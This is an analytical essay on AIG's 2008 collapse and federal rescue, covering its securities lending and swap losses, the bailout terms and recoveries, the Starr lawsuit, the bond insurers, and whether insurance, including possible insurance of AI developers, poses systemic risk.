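The problem first appeared in August 2007. AIG stopped putting new cash into mortgage securities and built up a cash cushion, partly by lending out more bonds. Peirce reports that this expanded the program from $70 billion in August to $94 billion in October, a higher peak than the quarterly figure. AIG was now using new borrowers' cash to repay old ones. It also offered borrowers higher returns than it was earning on their cash, and let them put up less cash for the bonds. By September 2008, Barclays was providing only $73 for every $100 of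 bonds, and Credit Suisse $80.

These concessions kept borrowers from leaving, but they used up the parent company's money. State rules still required $102 of collateral for every $100 of bonds, so the parent had to supply the difference. It also covered losses when the program sold securities. By the end of August it had put in $3.3 billion.

The regulators had planned to wind the program down slowly, and the US part of it had shrunk from $76 billion to $58 billion by September 2008. The plan could work only if the remaining borrowers were willing to wait, but on 15 September alone AIG paid out $5.2 billion to borrowers who wanted their money immediately. Between 12 and 30 September, borrowers demanded $24 billion, and nine of the twelve borrowers left the program completely. AIG could not raise that much from the mortgage securities it had bought. Their market value at the end of the month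 was about $23.5 billion, although AIG was owed roughly $40 billion on them.

### Where the two bets met

AIG's swap and securities lending businesses had different customers, contracts and managers, but both lost money when US mortgages went bad. Both also depended on AIG's credit rating. The swap contracts made this dependence explicit, while in securities lending a downgrade gave borrowers another reason to leave. When either business ran short of cash, it turned to the parent company.

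On 12 September, AIG's parent company had $8 billion available. Three days later, the shortfall on swap collateral was $12.4 billion, and another $5.2 billion went to securities borrowers that day. Until 2007, AIG had managed cash separately in each business, which one account called "fiefdoms," so nobody was responsible for checking whether the swap and securities lending businesses might need the same money in the same week.

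AIG's cash shortage came from its securities lending as well as its swaps. Peirce argues, as do McDonald and Paulson, that the common account leaves out about half of what happened by blaming the swaps alone. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said that AIG's difficulties "stemmed primarily" from collateral calls at AIG Financial Products. Securities lending cost AIG about $21 billion in 2008, compared with $28.6 billion for the swaps. In the second half of September, it drained more cash than the swaps did. Securities borrowers demanded $24 billion, while AIG's posted swap collateral rose by less than $13 billion, from $18.9 billion on 12 September to about $31.5 billion at the end of the month.

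State insurance regulators reply that the swaps caused the run. Eric Dinallo, then New York's insurance superintendent, said there would have been no federal rescue if AIG had only had its securities lending program. His deputy Michael Moriarty told the Congressional Oversight Panel that the insurers and their parent would have had enough assets to keep every insurer solvent. The Panel answered that this rests on "a big assumption," namely that the parent's assets were not needed at AIG Financial Products.

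David Merkel, an actuary who had worked at AIG, studied the insurers' regulatory filings and concluded that if AIG had had no swap unit and received no bailout, some of its life and mortgage insurers would have become insolvent, but the group would probably have survived. That seems about right. The swaps alone could have used up the parent company's cash, since AIG expected the downgrades to cost it more than $20 billion in collateral and termination payments. Securities lending roughly doubled the cash AIG had to find and brought the mortgage losses into the regulated insurance companies.

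### The hole in the life insurers

Eleven of AIG's life insurers had more than $5 billion in assets and took part in securities lending. McDonald and Paulson calculated how much regulatory capital each would have had at the end of 2008 without the money from the rescue. Eight would have had negative capital. The table shows six of the companies, with Peirce's figures for their capital a year earlier.

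| Insurer | Share of assets on loan, 2007 | Capital, end of 2007 | Securities lending losses, 2008 | Capital, end of 2008, without rescue money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG Annuity | 40 percent | $4.9bn | $7.1bn | −$2.8bn |
| Variable Annuity Life | 15 percent | $3.6bn | $3.6bn | −$0.7bn |
| American General Life | 31 percent | $3.2bn | $3.8bn | −$0.2bn |
| American International Life of New York | 35 percent | $0.7bn | $0.8bn | −$0.3bn |
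| SunAmerica Life | 27 percent | $6.0bn | $2.3bn | $3.4bn |
| American Life (ALICO) | 5 percent | $5.3bn | $0.5bn | $3.4bn |

A state regulator must take control of an insurer when its capital falls below 70 percent of a benchmark that reflects the company's risks, well before that capital reaches zero.

In late September 2008 the head of the state regulators' national association wrote that all of AIG's US insurers were financially sound. Part of the disagreement comes from adding the companies together. The eight shortfalls total about $5.0 billion, and the other three insurers would have had a total of $7.8 billion of capital, so the eleven combined look solvent. But a policyholder of AIG Annuity has a claim on that company, not on the other ten, and regulators in Arizona or Delaware would have had little reason to let a healthy insurer send its capital to a failing one in Texas.

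The calculation takes the year's losses as given. AIG might have sold its mortgage securities slowly and lost less if there had been no run. If the run had happened without a rescue, AIG would have had to sell even more of them at once and would probably have lost more.

### Short of cash, insolvent or both?

Nobody disputes that AIG ran out of cash. Whether it was also insolvent depends on the date, the prices used, and which AIG company is in question.

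AIG lost $99 billion in 2008, more than the $96 billion of capital it had at the start of the year. McDonald and Paulson give this as a reason to doubt that AIG was merely short of cash. But $62 billion of the loss came in the last quarter, after the rescue had begun, which makes the annual loss weaker evidence about AIG's solvency on 16 September. AIG lost $13 billion in the first half of the year and raised $20 billion in new capital in May, and by its own accounts it was still solvent when it ran out of money.

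Those accounts included many assets that AIG could not sell for close to their stated value. Bernanke nevertheless described AIG's problems as "classical liquidity needs" that a loan could meet, because AIG could offer shares in profitable insurance companies as security. The life insurers' losses count against this view because they reduced the value of the shares AIG was offering. Private banks that studied AIG that week concluded that the whole company was "not necessarily" worth as much as the cash it needed.

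The later write-downs show that AIG would still have lost money if it had been able to wait, but they were much smaller than the price falls of 2008. Several of the life insurers were probably insolvent without outside money, though the group as a whole may have been worth more than its debts if its owner could have waited years to sell. AIG had only a few days, and potential lenders had about as long to work out which of its businesses were sound.

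### The last days

Most of AIG's weaknesses were visible by August. The final report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) describes a mid-August list of six concerns, including the securities lending losses, the collateral calls, the rating triggers and AIG's limited standby credit. Willumstad had already asked Timothy Geithner, president of the New York Fed, on 29 July whether AIG could borrow from the central bank in a crisis. By Willumstad's account, Geithner answered that doing so might set off the run Willumstad was trying to avoid.

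The Congressional Oversight Panel reconstructed what followed:

- Friday, 12 September: Standard & Poor's warned that it might cut AIG's rating by up to three notches. Two AIG subsidiaries could not replace all of their maturing commercial paper, which is short-term corporate debt. AIG told the Fed that its cash would last two weeks without a downgrade, but that a downgrade could cost $18.6 billion within a week. Willumstad set out to raise $20 billion.
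- Saturday, 13 September: AIG's estimate of what it needed doubled to $40 billion. New York officials considered letting it take $20 billion of assets from its insurance subsidiaries. Investors lost interest as the estimate grew.
- Sunday, 14 September: The private equity firm J.C. Flowers and the German insurer Allianz offered $2 a share, on condition that the government also helped. Willumstad did not consider the offer credible. By evening he put the gap at $60 billion. Geithner again refused to lend.
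- Monday, 15 September: Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy shortly after midnight. Geithner then asked Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase to organize a private loan, and the banks drafted terms for $75 billion. The three agencies downgraded AIG that afternoon, and its share price fell 61 percent in the day. AIG had 48 hours to post the extra collateral, which meant that it would run out of cash on Wednesday.

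The private loan fell through overnight, and participants gave different reasons. New York Fed officials said that the banks could not determine how much cash AIG needed and that, after Lehman's failure, they wanted to keep their own cash. One of the banks said that AIG didn't have enough collateral to support the loan. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that private financing failed once the extent of AIG's needs became clearer. These explanations are compatible. The estimate of AIG's needs had tripled in three days, which gave lenders good reason to expect it to change again, whatever the company was worth.

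The Congressional Oversight Panel also blamed the government for concentrating on Lehman until it was too late, and for entrusting the effort to arrange a private loan to two banks that stood to gain from a public rescue. An earlier start would have given lenders more time to examine AIG, but it might not have raised $75 billion, since AIG had already been looking for capital for months.

On Tuesday, 16 September, the two subsidiaries that had lost access to commercial paper drew $11.1 billion from their credit lines. State regulators barred the parent from borrowing any more from its insurers. The Federal Reserve Board met at 8 a.m. and authorized the New York Fed to lend. That afternoon Geithner and the Treasury secretary told Willumstad that AIG could accept the terms or file for bankruptcy. Willumstad called at about 8 p.m. to say AIG's board had accepted. By the end of the month AIG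 had drawn $61 billion of the $85 billion loan.

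## Whom would AIG's failure have hurt, and whom did the rescue protect?

The $85 billion credit line was expensive. AIG had to pay interest at 8.5 percentage points above a benchmark rate for loans between banks. Wheeler (2015), the trial judge in the AIG shareholders' lawsuit *Starr International Company, Inc v. USA*, put the total interest rate at 12 percent, compared with at most 3.5 percent for other troubled firms such as Citibank and Morgan Stanley. AIG also owed 8.5 percent a year on any unused part of the line and a one-time fee of 2 percent. At these rates, the $61 billion it had drawn by the end of September 2008 would cost about $7.3 billion a year in interest, and the unused $24 billion would cost another $2 billion. AIG pledged its shares in nearly all its insurance companies as security, and the government replaced Willumstad as chief executive.

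The government also took 79.9 percent of AIG's equity, the same share the private banks had asked for in their draft the night before. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2018), which defended these terms, explains that officials wanted to be paid for the risk. The loan was the largest a Federal Reserve Bank had ever made to a private borrower, and AIG's insurance companies would probably have lost value in a bankruptcy. Officials also worried that if the Fed lent on easier terms than private banks, other troubled firms would come to it first. They also wanted to limit the windfall to AIG's shareholders, since thousands of other companies were failing without help.

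### From one loan to $182.3 billion

The credit line soon proved too small. On 8 October the New York Fed offered up to $37.8 billion more in cash by borrowing bonds from AIG, replacing the securities borrowers who were leaving. On 10 November AIG reported a quarterly loss of $24.5 billion, and the rating agencies were threatening another downgrade, which would have triggered more collateral calls.

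Officials announced a restructuring the same day. Treasury used money Congress had approved in October to buy $40 billion of AIG preferred stock, which paid a fixed 10 percent dividend and ranked ahead of common shares. AIG used the $40 billion to pay down the credit line. The New York Fed lowered the interest rate on the line by 5.5 percentage points and gave AIG five years to repay instead of two.

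The New York Fed also set up two companies to take over the assets that were draining AIG's cash. It named them after Maiden Lane, the street behind its building.

- **Maiden Lane II** bought the mortgage securities that AIG's life insurers still held from securities lending. It paid $20.5 billion for securities with a face value of $39.3 billion. The New York Fed lent $19.5 billion of this, and AIG put in $1 billion that would absorb the first losses.
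- **Maiden Lane III** bought the CDOs that AIG had insured from the banks that owned them, and the banks canceled their swaps in return. The New York Fed lent it $24.3 billion, and AIG put in $5 billion that would absorb the first losses. With the swaps gone, falling CDO prices could no longer cost AIG any collateral.

In April 2009 Treasury committed up to $29.8 billion more. That December the New York Fed exchanged $25 billion of its loan for preferred interests in two companies that held AIG's big foreign life insurers, AIA and ALICO. AIG paid off the credit line in January 2011. The government then converted its AIG stock into 92 percent of the company's common shares, and Treasury had sold them all by December 2012.

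The $182.3 billion is the sum of the maximum commitments under these arrangements, and AIG never used all of it. The two Maiden Lane companies could have borrowed $52.5 billion but borrowed only $43.8 billion. By May 2010, AIG had drawn $7.5 billion of Treasury's second commitment. The Congressional Oversight Panel put the total outstanding that month at $132 billion, including interest and unpaid dividends.

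### What taxpayers got back

Treasury reports that the government recovered its full commitment and made $22.7 billion on top.

| | Maximum commitment | Repaid or canceled, plus interest and gains | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Fed loans to AIG | $35.0bn | $41.8bn | $6.8bn |
| Preferred interests in AIA and ALICO | $25.0bn | $26.4bn | $1.4bn |
| Maiden Lane II and III | $52.5bn | $62.0bn | $9.5bn |
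| Treasury's preferred stock | $22.3bn | $23.2bn | $0.9bn |
| Treasury's common stock | $47.5bn | $51.6bn | $4.1bn |
| All support | $182.3bn | $205.0bn | $22.7bn |

(Wheeler's opinion in places describes the whole $22.7 billion as profit from selling AIG stock. Treasury's breakdown shows that stock contributed only about $5 billion.)

The $22.7 billion is how much more the government took in than it paid out. It doesn't account for how long the money was tied up or the chance of losing it. The Department of Justice converts it into a return of 5.7 percent a year. Private banks had refused to lend to AIG even in exchange for double-digit interest and ownership of most of the company, so 5.7 percent looks like a low return for the risk.

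A loss was also a real possibility. In 2010 the Congressional Budget Office expected taxpayers to lose $36 billion. Treasury eventually sold its common shares at an average price of $31.18. It needed about $28.70 per share to recover its investment in them, so an average price 8 percent lower would have wiped out its gain.

The accounts also leave out the rescue's effects on the wider economy. Taxpayers gained far more than $22.7 billion if the rescue prevented a deeper recession, but some of the cost is still to come if it led large firms and their lenders to expect future rescues.

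### What a default would have cost the banks directly

AIG had sold swaps on multi-sector CDOs to 21 counterparties, and on 16 September it was $11.4 billion behind on their collateral calls. In a bankruptcy, most creditors have to stop collecting while a court decides how to divide the assets, but US law exempts the holders of derivatives. The counterparties could therefore have canceled their swaps and kept the collateral they already had.

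Suppose a bank owns a CDO with a face value of $100 million that is now worth $50 million. It has asked AIG for $50 million of collateral and received $40 million. If AIG fails, the bank still has the CDO and the $40 million, and it joins AIG's other unsecured creditors in claiming the missing $10 million. It loses at most $10 million at that day's prices, but it must bear any further fall in the CDO's value itself.

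Six banks accounted for $10 billion of the $11.4 billion. McDonald and Paulson compared each bank's shortfall with its equity, or shareholders' capital. They also calculated how much in assets each bank would have had to sell to return to its earlier ratio of assets to equity.

| Bank | Shortfall | Share of equity | Asset sales to restore the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Société Générale | $4.2 billion | 7.6 percent | $128 billion |
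| Goldman Sachs | $2.5 billion | 5.4 percent | $59 billion |
| Merrill Lynch | $1.0 billion | 2.7 percent | $24 billion |
| UBS | $1.0 billion | 2.4 percent | $43 billion |
| DZ Bank | $0.7 billion | 7.0 percent | $47 billion |
| Rabobank | $0.6 billion | 1.3 percent | $12 billion |

No bank would have lost as much as a tenth of its equity, even if it had recovered nothing from AIG's estate. Goldman said it had bought protection against AIG's missing collateral, and if that protection had paid out, its loss would have been smaller than the table shows. These estimates assume the banks valued the CDOs correctly.

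Those who had borrowed AIG's bonds were safer still, because they could generally have kept the bonds. Borrowers who had put up less cash than the bonds were worth would have come out ahead. AIG's Texas companies had supplied 58 percent of the bonds on loan, and Texas law would have let borrowers act quickly even if a regulator seized the insurer. Borrowers of the other 42 percent might have had to wait.

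### How the damage could have spread

The asset sales in the table add up to $312 billion. Société Générale shows why the total is so large. It had about $30 of assets for every dollar of equity, so after a $4.2 billion loss it would have had to sell about $128 billion of assets to keep the same ratio. Sales on that scale could have pushed prices down for everyone.

McDonald and Paulson call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The estimate equals about 4.5 percent of the six banks' combined assets of $7 trillion. It is probably higher than actual sales would have been, because a bank could instead have raised new capital, cut its dividend or operated with less capital for a while. However, some of these options would have been hard to use that week, and the estimate includes only losses on CDO swaps. Bernanke later testified that banks had $50 billion of exposure to AIG through loans,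 credit lines and derivatives.

The banks would also have lost their hedges in a falling market. AIG paid out another $17.7 billion of swap collateral between the rescue and the end of 2008, $6.3 billion more than it owed on 16 September. Most of the extra presumably reflects further falls in CDO prices, which the banks would have borne themselves if AIG had failed.

If AIG had failed, European banks would have lost the swaps they used to reduce their capital requirements. They would have needed about $14.7 billion more capital under Basel I for the $230 billion of corporate loans that AIG covered. McDonald and Paulson doubt that losing the swaps would have mattered much. The loans were mostly sound, and regulators could have given the banks time to adjust.

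AIG's commercial paper looks more dangerous. Money market funds, which many savers treat like bank accounts, buy a lot of this short-term debt. Lehman Brothers had only about $5.7 billion outstanding, but its default led savers to pull their money out of the funds. The funds sold off commercial paper to repay them, which made it harder for sound companies to borrow. AIG had $20 billion outstanding and would have defaulted within days of Lehman.

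Lenders also couldn't tell who was exposed. The estimate that no bank would lose a tenth of its equity comes from documents that became public years later. Even the government's information was incomplete. On 16 September, officials could consult a chart of firms with significant exposure to AIG. Wheeler's opinion lists 19 institutions from that chart, and DZ Bank, which stood to lose 7 percent of its equity, is not among them.

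AIG had 76 million customers in more than 130 countries. Some of them owned life insurance or retirement products that they could cash in early, and news of a bankruptcy could have led many to do so at once. AIG's insurers would then have had to sell bonds in an already bad market. State regulators could have seized the US companies and delayed withdrawals, but several of those companies were short of capital. There is little direct evidence of how policyholders would have reacted, so this is one of the more speculative parts of the case.

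### Would it have been systemic?

The officials who approved the loan had no doubt that AIG's failure would have done severe damage. Bernanke said in a later lecture that it "would have been basically the end." Henry Paulson, then Treasury secretary, testified that the financial system could withstand Lehman's failure but that AIG's would have been a disaster. They were defending a very unpopular decision, which is a reason to discount their certainty.

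But the New York Fed's staff had raised the same fear beforehand. At 3:16 a.m. on 16 September, Geithner received a memo warning that an AIG bankruptcy could do more harm than Lehman's, because AIG's derivatives were more complex, its failure would be a bigger surprise, and Lehman's collapse had already shaken markets. The memo also mentioned AIG's retail businesses, and shows that the staff did not know how healthy the insurance companies were.

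The New York Fed officials' research had gaps. Four of the six banks with the largest shortfalls were European, yet they told the Congressional Oversight Panel that they had not discussed the effects on European banks with those banks' supervisors before approving the loan.

Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase walked away from the private rescue, but their refusal is weak evidence that AIG's failure would have done banks little harm. Every bank would benefit from a rescue no matter who paid for it, so each had a reason to let someone else pay. The two banks were also short of cash to lend. JPMorgan was providing $40 billion to $60 billion a night just to keep Lehman's brokerage business going.

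AIG's failure would probably have made the crisis much worse, mainly by deepening the panic in short-term lending. The direct losses on its swaps would not have brought down the six banks, and in a calmer year the financial system might have absorbed them easily. But in September 2008, lenders were already refusing to deal with firms that might be weak. Bernanke testified that 12 of the 13 most important US financial institutions had failed or were at risk of failing.

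Even so, officials might have been able to contain the damage without protecting every creditor. That same morning, New York Fed staff proposed letting AIG's parent company fail while the government took over the risk on about $38 billion of contracts that protected workers' pension savings. But the plan required an act of Congress, and AIG had about a day's cash left.

### Who received the money

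The banks with CDO swaps ended up with roughly $62 billion. News reports said this money came from taxpayers, but much of it did not depend on the rescue. The table uses figures from McDonald and Paulson for the CDOs that Maiden Lane III bought.

| What the banks received | Amount | Would they have had it without the rescue? |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral from AIG before the rescue | $18.5 billion | Yes, they would have kept it in a bankruptcy |
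| Collateral from AIG after the rescue | $16.5 billion | No |
| Maiden Lane III's payments for the CDOs | $26.8 billion | They would still have owned the CDOs |
| Total | $61.8 billion | |

The banks were paid in full because, for every $100 of face value, they had about $57 in collateral and sold the CDO for the other $43. The $16.5 billion was a clear benefit of the rescue, and the total is $17.7 billion with AIG's other credit default swaps included.

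The $26.8 billion is harder to classify because Maiden Lane III received CDOs in return. If it had overpaid for them, the excess would have been a gift to the banks. The typical CDO it bought beat a benchmark of similar mortgage securities by 14 percentage points, so the price does not look generous. Still, the banks benefited from having a buyer for assets that almost nobody wanted in late 2008.

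At least $58 billion of the rescue money dealt with AIG's securities lending. About $40 billion of this repaid the firms that had borrowed AIG's bonds. Most of those firms would have lost little if AIG had gone bankrupt. Another $19 billion rebuilt the capital of AIG's life insurers, $13.3 billion of it within two weeks of the first loan. The life insurers' policyholders were among the people who gained most from the rescue, although the public debate was almost entirely about banks.

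### Should the banks have taken a discount?

After the first loan, AIG tried to persuade its counterparties to cancel their swaps for less than full value. It made little progress, and the New York Fed took over the talks and told AIG to stop negotiating. The New York Fed didn't get any discounts either, and on 8 November it informed AIG that the banks would receive full value. AIG also gave up its right to sue the banks over the contracts, even for fraud.

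The Congressional Oversight Panel thought the government had given in too easily and should have tried to combine public and private money, or lent to AIG only on condition that it negotiate discounts. Customers who buy protection from a weak seller normally share the loss when the seller fails, but those who bought from AIG lost nothing. The Panel compared this to giving derivatives the same government protection as bank deposits. Large firms and their creditors could now expect similar treatment. By 2010, AIG's credit rating was five levels higher than it would have been without government support.

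The Panel was concerned about conflicts of interest involving the law firm Davis Polk & Wardwell, as well as Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase. Davis Polk represented the private lenders until their effort collapsed on the morning of 16 September, and within minutes it was working for the New York Fed. The Panel said this created the appearance that Wall Street was using public money to help itself.

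Officials replied that they had faced a "binary choice" between letting AIG fail and rescuing the whole company. Geithner told the Panel that a central banker should not push private firms into deals they did not want. He also testified that paying everyone in full was necessary to stop the panic. His point about panic has some merit. If the New York Fed had forced losses on swap holders, AIG's other creditors would have had good reason to fear losses too, and more of them might have demanded their money.

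The New York Fed's bargaining power also shrank quickly. In September the banks were waiting for $11.4 billion that they might never receive. Had they agreed to give up half of it in return for a rescue, AIG would have saved $5.7 billion. By the time Maiden Lane III bought their CDOs, the banks held $35 billion of collateral and CDOs worth about $27 billion, and they would have kept both if AIG had gone bankrupt. The government had also lent AIG so much by then that a threat to let it fail was hard to believe.

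The Panel was right that officials gave up a chance to share the cost with AIG's counterparties. The best time to do so was before the first loan, but officials then had only hours to reach an agreement with 21 counterparties, and the possible savings were small compared with the $85 billion they were about to lend. The stronger argument for a discount is that even a modest loss would have given the next buyer of protection a reason to check whether the seller could pay. The Panel conceded that a private rescue might have been impossible to arrange, and that the government had succeeded in preventing a financial collapse.

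### Did the government take too much from shareholders?

AIG's creditors got their money, but its shareholders lost most of their ownership. Starr International, a large shareholder that Greenberg controlled, sued the government in 2011 for more than $40 billion. Nearly 275,000 other shareholders joined the case. Starr argued that the government had no right to demand 79.9 percent of the company in return for a loan.

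After a 37-day trial, Wheeler ruled in June 2015 that Starr was right about the law. He held that the Federal Reserve Act let a Federal Reserve Bank make emergency loans at interest, but not take a borrower's shares or run its business. He also criticized the government for taking voting preferred stock when the Federal Reserve Board had approved warrants, which give their holder an option to buy shares later and carry no votes until then. By Wheeler's account, the switch avoided a shareholder vote and spared the government the cost of buying shares under the warrants, about $30 billion.

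Wheeler nevertheless awarded the shareholders no damages. The legal test was what their shares would have been worth if the government had not intervened, and he concluded that AIG would have gone bankrupt and the shares would have been worthless. One of AIG's advisers had told its board that 20 percent of something was better than 100 percent of nothing. Wheeler was uneasy that, under this test, officials could attach almost any condition to an emergency loan without having to pay damages, because a company saved by the government could never show a loss.

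On the day of the *Starr* ruling, the Federal Reserve (2015) said that the rescue had been "legal, proper and effective" and that its tough terms had protected taxpayers. Brookings' *Starr v. United States ruling favors legality over expediency* described the judgment as the first decisive court defeat for the government's response to the crisis, though one with limited practical effect.

The government paid $500,000 for the disputed shares, which by Wheeler's figures accounted for about $17.6 billion of Treasury's stock sales. They mattered less to the government's eventual control of AIG, because the roughly 1.09 billion shares Treasury received for money it invested later would alone have given it about 88 percent of the company, compared with the 92 percent it held.

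In 2017 an appeals court threw out the ruling on the equity stake (Justia, *Starr International Co. v. United States*, 2017). The court reasoned that if AIG gave up too many shares for its loan, the harm was to the company, and shareholders lost only as its part-owners. The right to sue therefore belonged to AIG, whose board had unanimously decided in January 2013 not to sue. The court did not decide whether the New York Fed had been allowed to take the shares. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 26 March 2018 (SCOTUSblog, *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*).

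## Was this a failure of insurance, and what did regulators change?

Most of AIG's revenue came from insurance, but insurers have argued since its collapse that insurance had little to do with it. If they are right, a company that only sells policies on AI should pose little danger to anyone except its owners and customers. But if AIG failed because it covered one enormous shared risk, selling only insurance policies would do much less to limit the danger.

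### The case for ordinary insurance

The Geneva Association, a research body whose members are the chief executives of large insurers, set out the industry's argument most fully in *Systemic Risk in Insurance* (2010). It assessed each of insurers' activities by its size, its links to the rest of finance, how easily other firms could replace it, and how fast losses would spread. It concluded that ordinary insurance poses no systemic risk, meaning a risk that trouble in the financial system will damage the whole economy. Customers pay their premiums up front, so an insurer doesn't depend on lenders who can withdraw their funding. Claims arrive slowly, and a failing insurer can stop selling policies and wind down over years.

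Insurers without large bank-like operations together received less than $10 billion of direct government support in the crisis, while banks received more than $1 trillion. The Geneva Association found only two activities that could be systemic if a firm did them badly on a huge scale: trading derivatives outside the regulated insurance companies, and misusing short-term funding, such as the cash from securities lending. AIG did both, and the Association wrote in a follow-up, *Considerations for Identifying Systemically Important Financial Institutions in Insurance* (2011), that "The AIG case is not an insurance debacle story."

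Scott Harrington, an insurance economist at the University of Pennsylvania, reached a similar view in *The Financial Crisis, Systemic Risk, and the Future of Insurance Regulation* (2009), a paper funded by a trade association of mutual insurers. He distinguished contagion from a common shock. Falling house prices hurt many firms directly, and they would have lost money even if they had never dealt with one another. He also pointed out that insurers hold more capital relative to their debts than banks do. He thought AIG's insurance subsidiaries could probably have paid their policyholders without the rescue, with help if necessary from the state funds that cover the claims of failed insurers.

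Academic research mostly supports the industry's position on ordinary insurance. Eling and Pankoke's *Systemic Risk in the Insurance Sector* (2016) reviewed 48 papers and found that traditional insurance neither adds to systemic risk nor makes insurers more vulnerable to a financial crisis.

### Where the defense is weaker

The Geneva Association wrote in 2010 that AIG's side businesses had done limited damage to its core insurance companies. McDonald and Paulson later calculated that eight of AIG's eleven large life insurers would have had negative capital without rescue money, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. The securities lending that hurt these insurers can reasonably be called a "non-core" activity, but that distinction would have mattered little to someone with an annuity from one of the eight.

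The economists David Cummins and Mary Weiss take a position between the two sides. In *Systemic Risk and The U.S. Insurance Sector* (2014), they agree that the core activities of US insurers are not systemic, but find that life insurers are vulnerable to crises within their own industry and that all insurers are exposed to the failure of the reinsurers they share. In *Systemic Risk and Regulation of the U.S. Insurance Industry* (2013), they had left open whether some core life insurance business might be systemic.

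Their conclusion depends partly on a demanding definition, under which an event is systemic only if it hits a large part of the financial system and seriously harms the real economy. The US liability insurance crisis of the 1980s, when many organizations struggled to find affordable cover, doesn't meet that definition. A similar crisis in AI insurance could leave hospitals or software firms without cover and still not count as systemic.

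Acharya and Richardson (2014), in *Is the Insurance Industry Systemically Risky?*, are more worried because they define a systemic crisis differently, as one in which the financial sector as a whole is so short of capital that no healthy firm can take over the work of a failing one. An insurer can contribute to this without defaulting on anybody, by selling less insurance or buying fewer bonds. They cite research showing that premiums jump after a catastrophe, even in markets the catastrophe didn't touch, and that lenders cut back on credit for at-risk properties after the California earthquakes of the 1990s. They admit they don't know whether the same thing happens outside catastrophe insurance.

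The two sides are closer than they sound, since hardly anyone thinks that a car insurer could bring down a bank or that AIG's swaps were harmless. It is harder to say what counts as ordinary insurance. Acharya and Richardson describe a traditional insurer as covering risks that are mostly unrelated. An insurer of AI developers could sell plain liability policies, avoid derivatives, and still not fit that description, because many of the risks it covers could be related.

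### The bond insurers

MBIA, Ambac and FGIC are the best available test of what happens when a regulated insurer takes on a correlated risk. They started by guaranteeing on-time payment of interest and principal on bonds issued by US cities and states, which rarely default. In the 1990s they moved into mortgage securities and other structured debt, and eventually guaranteed top layers of CDOs much like those AIG covered.

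State law required them to sell only this kind of insurance, which is why they are known as monolines. It also made them keep half of each year's premiums in a special reserve for ten years, according to Harrington. Even so, figures from The Geneva Association show that MBIA and Ambac each had only about $1.20 of equity in 2006 for every $100 of debt they guaranteed. By the end of 2008, MBIA had about 10 cents, and Ambac's equity was negative.

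Like AIG, the bond insurers often covered CDOs through credit default swaps. Typically a shell company sold the swap and the insurer guaranteed the shell's payments. But these swaps generally required the insurers to pay only when interest or principal went unpaid. They did not have to post collateral when a CDO's price or their own credit rating fell. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission attributed this to insurance rules, while the Geneva Association attributed it to the bond insurers not having enough cash to agree to anything else.

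There were exceptions. ACA, a smaller bond insurer, had agreed to post collateral if it lost its single-A rating. Standard & Poor's cut it to CCC in December 2007, and ACA survived the following weeks only because its counterparties agreed to wait. MBIA also ran an investment business for cities and other clients. When Moody's downgraded MBIA in June 2008, that business faced more than $7 billion in collateral and repayments, which MBIA had enough assets to cover. Many of the monolines' swaps also let the buyer demand the full market loss if the insurer became insolvent, so regulators had to be careful about how they intervened.

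| Insurer | First lost an AAA rating | What happened next | How its customers fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGIC | January 2008 | New York's regulator ordered it to stop paying claims in November 2009, and a court put it into rehabilitation in 2012 | A 2013 plan paid 17 percent of each approved claim at first and deferred the rest |
| Ambac | January 2008 | Wisconsin's regulator took control of its worst policies in March 2010, and the parent company filed for bankruptcy that November | Banks gave up guarantees on about $16 billion of CDOs for $2.6 billion in cash and $2 billion in notes |
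| MBIA | April 2008 | It moved its municipal business into a separate company in February 2009 and stopped selling other guarantees | Eighteen banks sued over the split, and the last of them settled in 2013 |

None of the three received loans or capital from the federal government. FGIC stopped payments 22 months after its first downgrade, and Ambac's parent took almost three years to reach bankruptcy. AIG's decline was also gradual at first, with 14 months between Goldman's first collateral call and the rescue. But it collapsed within days once the downgrades of 15 September entitled its counterparties to immediate cash. The monolines' regulators had time to negotiate, and the monolines' customers shared the losses, unlike AIG's counterparties.

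This comparison makes the monolines look somewhat better than they were. Some of their biggest customers were banks that received federal money, so taxpayers indirectly absorbed some of the losses. The monolines also harmed investors and borrowers well before they stopped paying claims. When a bond insurer lost its AAA rating, bonds that had relied on its guarantee for their own AAA rating lost it too, and investors had to write down their value. In February 2008, doubts about the monolines helped to freeze the market of about $330 billion for auction-rate securities, a type of debt issued by many US cities, hospitals and student lenders.

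So insurance regulation slowed the monolines' failure, but it didn't stop them from taking on a ruinous amount of correlated risk. The Geneva Association answers that they weren't traditional insurers either, and that regulators should treat them like banks. Their business was concentrated in one kind of risk, highly leveraged and dependent on a strong credit rating. That distinction is reasonable, but it makes the claim that insurance is safe much less informative. An insurer that specialized in AI would be just as concentrated, and might well depend as much on its rating.

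Harrington draws a more useful lesson from the monolines. The law kept them separate from other insurers, so their losses didn't reach anyone's home or life insurance.

### Who was supposed to be watching?

AIG had more than 400 regulators around the world, according to Peirce. Most were responsible for one company or one country. In the United States, each state supervised the insurers based there. Texas coordinated the work for life insurance, Pennsylvania for property and casualty, New York for personal lines such as car insurance, and Delaware for specialized cover.

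The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency that mainly oversaw savings banks, supervised the AIG group as a whole. It got the job in 1999 because AIG had opened a savings bank, which held 0.14 percent of the group's assets at the end of 2008. In 2007 France's banking regulator accepted the OTS as AIG's supervisor for the purposes of European law. The Geneva Association argues that this arrangement let AIG's London swap unit avoid supervision by the UK's financial regulator.

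Each supervisor was missing something important:

- State regulators had no authority over the swap unit. They tested whether each insurer had enough cash on its own, and generally did not test the whole group.
- New York's regulator was discussing securities lending with AIG by July 2006, but it supervised only three of the twelve US life insurers in the program. A separate AIG company invested the cash for all of them.
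- The OTS could look at the parent and the swap unit, but it believed that it generally could not examine insurers that other regulators supervised. About 85 percent of AIG, measured by capital, was in companies with other supervisors.

The OTS also underestimated risks that it knew about. It did not treat the swaps or the parent's guarantee as a threat to AIG's cash. If it had, it could have asked AIG to reduce them. It looked briefly at the swaps in 2007, advised AIG to revisit its models, and planned a thorough review for 2008. Congress abolished the agency after the crisis.

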